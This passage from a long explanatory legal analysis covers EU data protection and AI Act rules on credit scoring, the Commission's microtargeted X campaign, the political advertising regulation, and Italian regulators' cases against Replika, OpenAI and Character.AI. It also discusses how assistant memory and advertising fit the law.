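The browsing hours and the contacts decided the case. On income and repayment history alone, he scored 46 of 70 points, or 66 percent. If he had received 12 points for browsing hours, a typical score for someone who works during the day, he would have reached 62 and received the loan. The CJEU requires that he be able to understand which of his data the lender used, so an explanation that omits the browsing hours and the contacts would be incomplete, even if it truthfully said that he would have passed with a higher income. Without this requirement,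 a lender would have reason to mention only the least embarrassing of the many changes that would have led to a different result.

| What he can demand | Since 20 November 2026 | After 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of his data and his score | Yes, under Article 15 GDPR | The same |
| An explanation of the refusal | Yes, under Article 15(1)(h) GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive | The same; Article 86 of the AI Act adds little for him |
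| A review by a person | Yes, under Article 22(3) GDPR and the Directive | The same |
| Action against the banned inputs | Complaint to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority | The same |
| Compliance with the high-risk rules, including the FRIA | No | Complaint to the market surveillance authority if the lender breaches them |

If the lender relies on trade secrets, it must give the details to the data protection authority or a court. The applicant can also claim compensation under the GDPR if the unlawful use of his data caused him damage. He cannot demand the loan. The lender must reassess him without the two inputs but may still refuse him, for example because it sets a higher threshold for everyone.

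His position would change more in December 2027 if he had applied for a mortgage, a phone contract or private health insurance, and an employee had really made the decision. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor the Consumer Credit Directive would then help him, and Article 86 of the AI Act could be his only EU right to an explanation of the software's role.

Under the AI Act, a lender with an older system owes refused applicants no explanation until the system's design changes significantly, because the high-risk rules do not apply to it before then. To judge whether a bank's system has changed that much, the European Commission's draft suggests consulting the existing rules on material changes to the internal models banks use to calculate their capital.

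## The European Commission's campaign on X and political targeting

The European Commission, which proposed both the GDPR and the AI Act, has broken data protection law with targeted advertising. In 2023 its home affairs department paid for advertisements on X, formerly Twitter, to promote a bill that would let authorities order messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material. Critics call the bill "chat control" because it could undermine encryption.

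### Choosing an audience by leaving people out

The department told X which users should not see the advertisements. According to noyb, the campaign in the Netherlands excluded people interested in keywords such as "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Alternative für Deutschland", "Giorgia Meloni", "Christian" and "Christian-phobia". noyb concluded that the Commission wanted to reach liberal and left-wing users and avoid conservative ones.

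Excluding people requires a profile, just as selecting them does. X can only skip users interested in Meloni if it has inferred from their behaviour which users those are. Advertisers use interests such as Brexit as a stand-in for political opinions, although an interest in Brexit is not itself a political opinion. The Court of Justice's reasoning in Meta's case implies that such inferences are sensitive data even when they are wrong.

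The Commission might have excluded keywords for a more innocent reason, to keep its message out of hostile debates, as advertisers often do with controversial terms. That could explain the exclusion of "#Qatargate", which refers to a corruption scandal in the European Parliament, but it hardly explains "Christian". A different motive would not have made the data less sensitive.

noyb complained to the EDPS, which oversees the EU's institutions, on 16 November 2023. Jones (2023) reported for Euronews that the complaint described the microtargeting as unlawful. noyb also criticised the content of the advertisements, which relied on the Commission's own opinion polls. noyb said that these polls had not told participants about the bill's drawbacks.

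On 13 December 2024, the EDPS found that the Commission was a controller and had no legal basis for using the data, and reprimanded it. The Commission had chosen the keywords, and X, which held the data, had matched them to users. X may also be responsible, and noyb has complained about X to the Dutch data protection authority. Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data* (2024) quotes the Commission as saying that it took note of the decision and would assess it.

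### The GDPR's twin for EU institutions

The EU's own institutions follow Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, the law behind the Single Resolution Board's case, instead of the GDPR. It defines profiling in the same way, and its Article 10 protects special categories of data as Article 9 of the GDPR does. Unlike the GDPR, it does not include legitimate interests as a legal basis, so the Commission could not have relied on them as Meta did in 2023. The Commission needed explicit consent to use data on political opinions for this campaign, and X's users had not given it.

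EU institutions face much lower fines than companies. noyb says the EDPS considered a fine unnecessary because the Commission had stopped the practice. But under Article 66 of Regulation 2018/1725, the EDPS can fine an institution only if it disobeys an earlier order. Even then, the maximum for using sensitive data unlawfully is €50,000 per infringement and €500,000 a year. By comparison, Grindr paid about €5.5 million for revealing its users' sexual orientation to advertisers.

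### The regulation on political advertising

Under the GDPR, a political party may target people by their opinions if those people explicitly consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) on political advertising removes this option online. The Commission proposed the regulation in November 2021, before its own campaign on X, and most of it has applied since 10 October 2025.

The regulation's broad definition of political advertising covers messages, normally paid for, by or on behalf of a political actor such as a party, candidate or minister. It also covers anyone else's message that is "liable and designed" to influence an election, referendum, voting behaviour, or a legislative or regulatory process. It excludes opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

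Article 18 allows online political advertisers and platforms to use personal data for targeting only under three conditions:

- The controller collected the data from the person concerned, so it cannot buy them from a data broker.
- The person has explicitly consented to the use of their data for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting involves no profiling that uses special categories of data.

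Consent cannot lift the third condition, because Recital 77 rules out the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR. Recital 79 applies the Court's reasoning on inferred traits to this ban and adds that the ban applies however an advertiser labels the group.

The three conditions also apply to "ad-delivery techniques", the platform's own software for increasing an advertisement's reach. They therefore cover software like Facebook's, which skewed the audience for job advertisements without any instruction from the advertiser.

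If a cyclists' association in Utrecht pays a platform to promote a bill on bicycle lanes, the advertisement is political even when no election is near. The association may show it to everyone, or beside a cycling video, because neither requires personal data. To show it to people who often watch cycling videos, the association needs their separate, explicit consent. It may not exclude followers of a farmers' party, even with their consent.

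Users who refuse consent must get an equivalent way to use the service without political advertising. Advertisers and platforms may not target anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be at least one year below the voting age. A political advertisement must carry a label and a notice that gives the sponsor's name and the amount spent. If the targeting uses personal data, people must also be told which groups the advertiser chose, which kinds of data it used, and whether an AI system helped select the groups. The AI Act does not require advertisers to tell people any of this.

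### Why Google and Meta left the market

Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. In *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024), published in November 2024, Google said the definition of political advertising could cover a very wide range of issues that it could not reliably identify at scale. It also said that there was no reliable data on every local election in 27 countries, and that technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline.

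In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta objected mainly to the limits on targeting and delivery. It said it faced an "impossible choice" between leaving the market and offering a product that worked for neither advertisers nor users, with no guarantee that regulators would accept it. Meta has banned advertisements about politics, elections and social issues in the EU since 6 October 2025. TikTok and LinkedIn already banned political advertising worldwide. According to Pulse-Z, X remains vague about its policy.

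Meta could have sold political advertisements that appear to all adults or beside related content. These would have been less effective, and Meta would have had to switch off the forecasting software that normally selects who sees an advertisement, but those are commercial reasons for leaving, not legal ones. Google's complaint about the definition is stronger, as the example of the cyclists shows.

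Liberties' *Joint Civil Society Statement* (2024), signed by 16 organisations, pointed out that even after leaving, Google still has to recognise political advertisements in order to remove them. The signatories expected the decision to hurt small campaigns and civil society groups most, and established parties least.

### What happened after the bans

The evidence is mixed on who lost when political advertisements disappeared. *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026), by Who Targets Me, an organisation that tracks political advertising, examined about €14 million of political advertising in the three months before Germany's 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of this, while the Greens spent around ten times as much and the CDU and SPD around five times as much each. Who Targets Me believes that the disappearance of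 these advertisements probably helped to shape the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt. Its figures measure each party's spending but not the advertisements' effect on votes.

In Hungary, the ban affected the ruling party most. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the "post-reality" and post-advertisement era* (2026) calculates that politicians, agencies and groups linked to Fidesz spent €9.2 million in the first nine months of 2025, 87 percent of all political advertising on Google and Meta in the country. A University of Technology Sydney page (UTS, 2026) reports that journalists at the fact-checking site Lakmusz consider the shutdown a net benefit because it severely disrupted Fidesz's propaganda. Fidesz lost the April 2026 election, but many things besides the ban had changed.

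Many advertisements still got through. According to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*, Fidesz candidates placed 181 political advertisements on Facebook in January 2026, and Meta removed 19 of them as political. Others came from pages with no obvious party connection. Political Capital describes a page called "Not Our War", which had a few hundred followers and ran 380 advertisements with AI-generated videos about the danger of war. Some of the videos were viewed hundreds of thousands of times.

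*EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that researchers searched the platforms' advertising archives for the names of parties and of the 753 candidates in Cyprus's May 2026 election. They found that Meta had let through at least 2,457 political advertisements and TikTok 887. Meta removed fewer than 1 percent of the advertisements identified during the election while they were still running. On Google, the researchers found one advertiser with 15 advertisements.

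Carolan attributes the difference between Google and Meta to how they check advertisements. Google verifies who the advertiser is, whereas Meta looks mainly at the content and did not check whether a buyer was a candidate. Google's result only partly weakens its claim that it could not identify political advertising, because a search for names finds campaign advertisements but misses those about issues, which Google had described as the difficult ones.

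A political advertisement misclassified as ordinary advertising also escapes the new disclosure rules. Liberties monitored the Hungarian election and found less transparency than before the ban, because misclassified advertisements carry no information about spending or targeting. The platform may also deliver them using the same behavioural profiles as commercial advertisements, which Article 18 was meant to prevent. Hungary could do little about this, since by January 2026 it had neither named an authority to enforce the regulation nor set penalties.

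The EU opened a pilot version of its public archive of political advertisements on 12 October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026). Using the archive is voluntary for now, and the two largest sellers of political advertisements have left the market. Three weeks later, the Commission met companies and other interested groups to discuss how to make the rules clearer and easier to follow.

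### AI systems intended to influence votes

Annex III, point 8(b), of the AI Act lists AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or to influence whether or how people vote. A system is covered even if it fails, because only its intended purpose counts.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems give three examples: software that optimises the targeting and delivery of political advertisements within the limits of Regulation 2024/900, a chatbot that tries to persuade voters to support a candidate, and a voting advice application that uses AI to match people's answers with parties' positions. A general recommender system that happens to show political videos is not covered, because it is not designed to affect votes.

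Point 8(b) exempts systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as tools for campaign administration or logistics. Parties can therefore use AI to schedule rallies, assign volunteers or draft slogans for staff to review without meeting the high-risk requirements. The draft also exempts software that analyses a party's past donors to predict who will give again, because only campaign staff see the result. Such software profiles people using data that reveal their political opinions, so Article 9 of the GDPR still applies in full.

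The exemption is harder to apply to software that ranks voters by how easily they could be persuaded and gives volunteers a list of doors to knock on. Only the volunteers see the list, so a party could call the software a logistical tool. Yet it determines which voters hear the message, just as targeting software does online. The draft does not cover this case. The better reading is that selecting voters for persuasion goes beyond logistics, but the words "directly exposed" give the party a serious argument.

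### Would these rules have covered the X campaign?

Point 8(b) would not have covered the Commission's campaign. The draft requires a link to an election or referendum, but the advertisements promoted a bill. The Netherlands held a general election in November 2023, but the campaign did not support any party, and an incidental effect on voters is not enough.

X's targeting software could still be high-risk, because the AI Act classifies the system rather than each campaign that uses it. If X offered the same software for election advertisements, the software would fall under point 8(b), and the Commission could have a deployer's duties even when advertising a bill. None of these duties would forbid choosing an audience by political opinion.

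Regulation 2024/900 would very probably have prohibited the campaign if it had applied in 2023. It covers attempts to influence a legislative process, including those by EU institutions. The Commission could invoke the exemption for official communication that explains a policy, but that exemption does not cover messages designed to influence the legislative process. Recital 23 lists the choice of audience among the signs that a message is designed to do so, and an institution that only wanted to inform people about a bill would have little reason to exclude conservatives.

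The campaign would then have violated Article 18 in two ways, because users had not given separate consent and the targeting used inferred political and religious views. Rewriting the consent screen would have fixed only the first problem. The EDPS would supervise such a case today, but the maximum fines would be just as low.

### Faces and clicks

Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act prohibits biometric categorisation systems that sort individuals by using their biometric data to infer their political opinions, race, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. For example, an advertising screen in a shopping centre may not use passers-by's faces to infer how they vote. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or some uses in law enforcement.

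Under the AI Act, biometric data come from the technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Behavioural characteristics include the way someone walks or the rhythm of their typing, but not which pages they read, so the ban does not cover data on clicks and searches.

| How someone infers political opinions | AI Act | Data protection and advertising law |
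|---|---|---|
| From a face, to choose any advertisement | Banned | Article 9 GDPR also applies |
| From clicks, to target an election advertisement | High-risk from December 2027 | Banned by Regulation 2024/900 |
| From clicks, to target an advertisement for a bill | Not high-risk on that ground alone | Banned by Regulation 2024/900 |
| From clicks, to sell newspaper subscriptions on a social network | Not high-risk | Banned by the Digital Services Act |
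| From clicks, to rank videos in a feed | Not high-risk | Normally needs explicit consent under the GDPR |

There are reasons to treat faces more strictly. People cannot leave their face at home or clear it like a browsing history, and a camera can record people who have never opened an account. It is also scientifically doubtful that a face reveals political opinions. But this doubt makes the ban less important in practice, because a company can learn more about someone's politics from a month of their clicks, and the method makes little difference to the person who receives the message.

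## Replika and the inference of emotion from conversation

Clicks give only indirect evidence of how someone feels, but people who use a companion chatbot describe their feelings in words, sometimes every day. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, has examined one such chatbot, Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka develops and runs.

### What the companion records

Garante Privacy's decision on the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), describes how each user creates a "virtual companion", decides whether it will be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, and then types or talks to it. Luka presented Replika as a way to improve and track one's mood, reduce anxiety, learn to socialise and find love. The replies come from a large language model, which is software that has learned from vast amounts of text which words are likely to follow others.

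Luka told the authority that, to run the chat, it kept each user's basic profile and could also keep the topics they talked about, the questions they asked and the interests they selected. It said it also collected users' reactions to replies, their ratings of conversations ("happy", "neutral" or "sad") and short extracts that gave these ratings context, in order to improve the model. It said it removed names and other identifiers from the extracts and shuffled them, and that it did not use conversations for advertising.

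Luka also said that it did not profile anyone, a denial the authority recorded but did not test. Whether Luka was right depends on what the software does with the messages. Suppose a man writes to a companion chatbot every night after his divorce. If the software only answers his last few messages, Luka could argue that it does not evaluate him. But suppose it stores that he feels worst on Sundays, worries about money and calms down when asked about his daughter, and uses this to decide how to start the next conversation. It is then analysing his personal circumstances and predicting his reactions, which is profiling under Article 4(4) of the GDPR. An app that tracks its users' moods can hardly avoid profiling them.

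### The block of 2023 and the fine of 2025

On 2 February 2023, after press reports and its own checks, the authority ordered Luka to stop using the data of people in Italy. It was mainly worried about children, who could receive sexually explicit replies. Luka blocked the app in Italy. In June the authority suspended the order on several conditions, including a better privacy notice, an age check at registration and a waiting period before a child who had been turned away could enter another date of birth.

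Formal proceedings followed in February 2024, and Luka did not respond to the charges. The April 2025 decision assessed the service as it stood on the day of the block, found three groups of breaches, and recorded what had changed since.

| Issue | On 2 February 2023 | In April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The notice mentioned contract, consent and other authorisation in general terms, without linking them to particular uses. It gave no basis for improving the model. | Corrected. The notice gave a legal basis for each use. |
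| Privacy notice | It was only in English, gave no storage periods, did not say that Replika was for adults only and could mislead users about transfers to the United States. | Partly corrected. It now said that users must be over 18, but the other three faults remained. |
| Age checks | There were none. Luka asked only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block users who said they were minors. | Partly corrected. Users could change their date of birth after registering, or avoid the 24-hour wait with a private browser window and another email address. |

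The software was also supposed to detect from a conversation that a user was probably under 18. In April 2025, it prompted users to confirm their age only if they said outright that they were minors.

In its press release *AI* of 19 May 2025, Garante Privacy announced a €5 million fine and a new inquiry into how Luka trains the model. A note on the press release mentions a pending appeal.

The authority dropped the charge that Luka had ignored the GDPR's rules on children's consent. It reasoned that Luka did not need a legal basis for using minors' data because it did not offer Replika to them. This is generous to a company that excluded children on paper but did nothing to keep them out, although the missing age checks were a separate breach.

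The first row of the table offers limited reassurance because the authority checked only whether Luka named a legal basis, not whether that basis was valid. Luka relied on contract for the chat and on legitimate interests for improving the model. The contract argument is stronger here than it was for Meta's advertising, since a chatbot must process users' messages to answer them. It is less clear that the contract requires Luka to keep those messages for years.

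Legitimate interests are harder to defend as a legal basis. The Court of Justice asked in Meta's case what users can reasonably expect, and few people who confide in a "therapist" expect the company to reuse extracts from their conversations. Luka's undated DPIA did not weigh the company's interests against those of its users. The authority left both questions to the new inquiry and does not appear to have announced a result.

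### The OpenAI fine that a court annulled

Eight weeks after blocking Replika, the same authority temporarily banned ChatGPT. A fault on 20 March 2023 had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The authority lifted the ban in April on conditions, including that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, run an information campaign in the Italian media.

In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024), the authority found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. It also objected that OpenAI had not reported the March incident to it, had no system for checking users' ages and had not carried out the campaign. It ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television,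 in newspapers and online.

OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled all of it because the Italian authority had no longer been competent to take it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act on its own territory. But on 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary and so became the lead authority. The Italian authority had notified its charges three weeks earlier and decided on them almost nine months later. Under a 2019 EDPB opinion, a case still open when a company gains a lead authority passes to that authority.

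The Italian authority argued that the opinion applied only to ongoing breaches. It had sent those to Ireland and kept the ones it considered complete before February 2024. The court found no basis for this distinction in the GDPR. Under such a distinction, an authority would have to examine the substance of each breach before it knew whether it could handle the case, and two authorities could end up dealing with parts of the same conduct. Other national authorities had already handed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

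The judge did not examine OpenAI's nine other objections, so the case leaves open whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training data. Any new decision on that would normally fall to the Irish regulator. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the judgment a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits.

The judgment could matter for Replika. Luka told the authority in 2023 that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch regulator competent. The authority did not believe this claim, because Luka gave no company name, address or documents, and its own terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. If Luka could prove in court that the Dutch establishment existed before April 2025, the reasoning in the OpenAI case would support its appeal.

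### Character.AI in 2026

The authority turned next to Character.AI, a service whose users, including minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* reports that the authority fined the US operator, Character Technologies, €158,000 on 3 July 2026 and ordered it to correct its practices. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the authority found faults in the privacy notice, the protection of minors and the age checks. The company was also late writing its DPIA and appointing an EU representative, which the GDPR requires of companies that serve people in the EU without having an establishment there.

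Character Technologies' fine is about 3 percent of Luka's. The authority did not find that Character Technologies had breached Article 6, on legal basis, or Article 9, on sensitive data. After three cases about chatbots, no final decision has settled whether a company may use what people confide to a chatbot. The proposed KIDS Act would set rules for chatbots that minors use.

### Voices, faces and typed words

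The AI Act's rules on inferring emotions depend on the data the software uses. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". This data includes the rhythm of someone's typing but not the meaning of the words, as in the ban on inferring political opinions from faces. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a smartwatch that uses heart rate to detect feelings would be high-risk.

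The software must also infer an emotion, not just record what a face or body does. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that concluding someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, while merely detecting their smile does not. Tiredness counts as a physical state, so a system that detects a lorry driver's fatigue is not covered.

Suppose the translator in Bologna tells his companion, "I'm fine, just tired." The software is an emotion recognition system if it concludes that he is sad from his flat, slow voice or, when he types the same words, from how haltingly he types. It does not count as one if it draws that conclusion only from the words themselves and what he wrote last week. An app with a voice function could stay outside the definition by converting speech into text and analysing only the text, although it would lose the tone of voice.

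| What the software analyses | Companion app used at home | Workplace or school |
|---|---|---|
| Voice, face or heart rate | High-risk from December 2027; users must be told since August 2026 | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Rhythm of typing | The same | The same |
| Meaning of the words | Not emotion recognition | Not banned, on the Commission's reading |

Under Article 5(1)(f), the ban in the last column, employers may not use webcams or voice recognition to track employees' emotions, as BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports. Replika is neither an employer nor a school, so the ban would not apply to it even if it listened to users' voices.

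Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, and its wording does not mention biometric data. The Commission nevertheless limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, relying on the definition in Article 3(39) and on Recital 44. Its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices therefore treat the analysis of written text as outside the ban. An employee whose company scans staff messages for signs of resentment could argue for the literal reading, but Recital 44 counts against this reading because it bases the ban on doubts about whether expressions and other biometric signals reliably reveal emotions.

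One reason to treat text and voice data differently is that people control their words better than their voices. That reason is weak for companion chatbots, whose users come to say what they feel. The AI Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability could still apply to a chatbot that used someone's loneliness against them, but a regulator would have to prove significant harm, as it would for TikTok's feed.

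### What software can infer from ordinary text

Language models can also infer things that people did not mean to disclose. Someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", for example, probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich collected comments by 520 Reddit users. They had human readers, and then several language models, infer eight characteristics of each user from the comments, such as age, income and place of residence. The best model, GPT-4, agreed with the human readers about 85 percent of the time on its first guess and about 95 percent within three guesses. It also cost roughly a hundredth as much as the human readers.

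The test compared the model's output with readers' conclusions, not with facts the users had confirmed, so it shows that a model can do what an attentive reader can. The model is cheaper, which makes it possible to do this to every user.

Psychological traits are harder to infer. In 2024 Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate the personalities of Facebook users from their status updates, and compared the estimates with the users' own questionnaire answers. The average correlation was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The estimates therefore explained less than a tenth of the variation in users' questionnaire scores.

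Both studies used public posts to test models that are now far out of date. A companion chatbot has months of private conversation with one person, much of it about feelings, so its inferences are probably better. Even inaccurate inferences fall under the GDPR, because a wrong guess about someone is still personal data.

### When a confession becomes health data

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines data concerning health as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. If the translator writes that he takes an antidepressant, the message is plainly health data, whereas "Rough day" is not. Most of what people tell a companion chatbot falls in between, such as that they have not slept properly for a month or no longer enjoy seeing friends.

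The Court of Justice's test in Meta's case is whether data can reveal sensitive information, even if the company is not looking for it. By that standard, a single remark about a bad night is probably not health data, but a record of low moods, poor sleep and lost appetite over six weeks probably is, because a doctor would use the same information to diagnose depression. An app that promises to track its users' moods and reduce their anxiety would struggle to argue that it builds such a record by accident.

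A serious objection to such a broad reading is that people also write about their sadness in emails, and nobody expects an email provider to obtain explicit consent for each one. But an email provider can deliver a message without analysing its meaning, whereas a chatbot has to analyse it to reply.

Luka argued in 2023 that it did not collect special categories of data, and that users who shared such information spontaneously had given explicit consent. The two claims are inconsistent, because Luka would not need consent for data it did not collect. Sharing sensitive information is also different from permitting a particular use of it. A user who writes about a panic attack wants an answer, and has not agreed that the company may keep the message indefinitely or use extracts to improve its model. Such consent could not have been specific or informed either, because Luka's notice in February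 2023 did not distinguish between these purposes.

The other exceptions in Article 9 hardly help. Someone who confides in an app has not made the information public, and the exception for medical care requires a professional bound by secrecy, which a chatbot "therapist" is not. A company in Luka's position would therefore need to ask for explicit consent before the first conversation, with separate requests for the chat and for improving the model. The user's consent would still not cover other people. If the translator writes about his former wife's drinking, he discloses health data about her, and he cannot consent for her.

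The authority's urgent order of February 2023 listed Article 9 among the provisions Luka might have infringed. The formal charges a year later omitted it, so the decision does not address Luka's argument.

### "You are talking to an AI"

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to comply. One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually do, but a sentence in the terms and conditions or a vague label such as "assistant" is not enough. The Commission thinks AI companions will probably also need to give periodic reminders, because users may become emotionally attached or dependent. Any chatbot covered by the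 rule must disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

A reminder that Replika is software may help a user who has begun to treat it as a person, but most people who download it already know this because Luka offers it as such. They may not know what the company keeps and infers about them, and Article 50(1) does not require this to be disclosed. The European Commission says that the Article 50(1) notice serves a different purpose from the information duties in data protection law and does not affect them.

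The notice that Article 50(3) requires for emotion recognition is almost as limited. If the translator's companion inferred his emotions from his voice, the company would have to tell him that an emotion recognition system was operating, but the AI Act would not require it to say why, or what else it did with the recording. If the companion inferred them only from his words, the company would not have to give him this notice.

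| What the user might want to know | Which law requires the company to say it |
|---|---|
| Am I talking to a machine? | AI Act, Article 50(1) |
| Is it reading emotions from my voice? | AI Act, Article 50(3) |
| What do you use my messages for, on what legal basis, and for how long? | GDPR, Article 13 |
| What have you stored and inferred about me? | GDPR, Article 15, if the user asks |

Even the GDPR does not clearly require a company to tell people that it profiles them. Article 13 expressly requires this only for the solely automated decisions covered by Article 22, which rarely include a chatbot's choice of words. Recital 60 says more broadly that people should be told about profiling and its consequences, and regulators can use it to interpret the general duty of transparency. For Replika's Italian users, the answers to the third question were still incomplete in April 2025 and available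 only in English.

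## AI assistants that remember their users and carry advertising

Unlike Replika, which Luka sold as a companion, general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI began as tools for answering questions and at first kept no memory between conversations. In 2025 and 2026 their makers added memory and links to users' email, and began using some conversations to select advertisements. An assistant can now profile its users much as the Lyon shop does, but from messages that people would not type into a shop's website.

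### How an assistant remembers

A language model does not learn from the conversation it is having. Memory is separate software around the model, and it typically works like this:

1. The company stores each conversation under the user's account.
2. Software picks out details that may be useful later and saves them as short notes, such as "vegetarian" or "worried about money".
3. When the user asks something new, the software finds the notes that seem relevant and places them in front of the question.
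4. The model reads the notes together with the question and adapts its answer.

Training uses the same conversations to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its replies. A company can quickly delete a note from the assistant's memory of a user, but it has no reliable way to remove one person's messages from a trained model.

As with Replika, storing a memory is profiling only if it involves evaluating the user. Recording a user's statement that she is a vegetarian does not evaluate her, but inferring from her questions about rent and overdrafts that she is short of money does.

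In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, where it had previously relied on selected notes. OpenAI initially excluded the European Economic Area, then offered the feature there as a setting that users had to turn on. This fits the GDPR's rule on data protection by default better than a memory that is on automatically, but turning on the setting is valid consent only if the user knows what the company will store and why.

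### Advertising reaches the conversation

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to select the posts and advertisements they see on its networks. Someone who asks the assistant about hiking might see advertisements for boots on Instagram. Meta excluded the EU from the launch. It also said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to select advertisements.

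OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free and cheapest paid plans. It said that advertisements would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would keep advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It matched advertisements to the topic of the conversation, and could also use past chats and the user's earlier reactions to them.

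The most important question under EU law is whether the company uses a profile to choose the advertisement. An advertisement for boots below an answer about hiking routes can be contextual, because the company needs no profile to place it. If the same advertisement appears below an answer about tax because the user asked about hiking last month, the company has used a profile. After the Court of Justice's judgment in Meta's case, consent is the only realistic legal basis for advertising built on large behavioural profiles, and records of conversations are more intimate than records of clicks. Meta would also need consent under the Digital Markets Act before combining data from its assistant with data from Instagram.

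Excluding sensitive topics reduces the harm but leaves a legal problem. To set aside a conversation about depression, software must first recognise the topic, which is already a use of health data. The exclusion also depends on how well the software sorts conversations. A question about which foods to avoid could concern a diet, an allergy or a pregnancy.

### The Irish statement on private communications

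An assistant that can read its user's email has access to information about everyone who writes to that user. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the large technology companies under the GDPR. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, describes recent talks with several of these companies but does not name them.

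Several companies had planned to train their models on data that AI agents (assistants that can act in other services) extract from private messages. The regulator told them that such training seriously intrudes on the private space of users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. The companies have committed not to do it. The regulator will check that they keep this commitment and may take further action.

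Its second concern was sensitive data, for example when a user connects an agent to a health app. Its position here is less absolute, since companies may not train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Several companies, but not all, have committed not to use it, and talks continue.

The regulator also worries about people who write to a user without knowing that an agent reads the messages. If a man emails his sister about his hepatitis and an assistant connected to her inbox summarises the message, the GDPR does not apply to her private use of her own mail, but it does apply to the company that provides the assistant. The company cannot rely on its contract with her, because that basis covers only the data of the parties to the contract. Legitimate interests might cover summarising an ordinary message, but this one contains health data, and the brother has not consented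 to its processing. On a strict reading of Article 9, the company has no exception that allows it to process his message.

An assistant that remembers its user's messages can build a lasting record of the people who wrote them, which a company can search and reuse. Letting others read one's mail is not new, which is a reasonable objection to treating assistants differently. A secretary who opens her employer's letters learns about the writers without their having a say, and email providers scan messages for spam, but neither usually builds such a record. A summary that the software discards once the sister has read it is much easier to defend than a note in her assistant's memory that her brother has hepatitis.

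The Irish statement covers only model training. A company could therefore keep its commitment not to train on private messages and still store their contents in an assistant's memory or use them to select advertisements. The regulator says it will continue to assess other issues with agents but does not list them. Under the general rules, companies can also still train on what people type directly to an assistant, and the regulator reminds users that they can opt out.

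The Data Protection Commission obtained these commitments through supervision, which it had described three months earlier in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies take part voluntarily, and the regulator tries to influence a product before launch, separately from any formal inquiry. It reports a significant increase in this work on AI, partly because of generative AI.

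Supervision can prevent an intrusion that a fine would only punish years later. This matters for training, which companies cannot easily undo. However, the public learns only what the regulator chooses to publish. A formal decision would have set out the facts and the legal reasoning, and a court could have reviewed it. The December statement gives a clear conclusion about private messages but little of the reasoning that a company outside the talks would need to apply it to a different product.

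### When an assistant becomes high-risk

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as GPT, from the system that people use, such as ChatGPT. The model's provider has its own duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. As with Facebook's advertising software, whether the assistant is high-risk depends on whether its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III.

In paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission applies the same reasoning to general-purpose systems as to advertising tools. An assistant that its provider presents as broadly applicable is therefore likely to be high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes the high-risk uses. The Commission looks at the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, marketing and technical documentation together, and expects the provider to describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently"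 in all of them.

Recruitment shows how the test would work.

| How the provider presents the assistant | Likely result under the draft |
|---|---|
| "Helps with any task at work", with no limits | High-risk, because ranking job applicants is an obvious use |
| The terms forbid recruitment decisions, but a video on the website shows a manager ranking CVs | High-risk, because the marketing promotes what the terms forbid |
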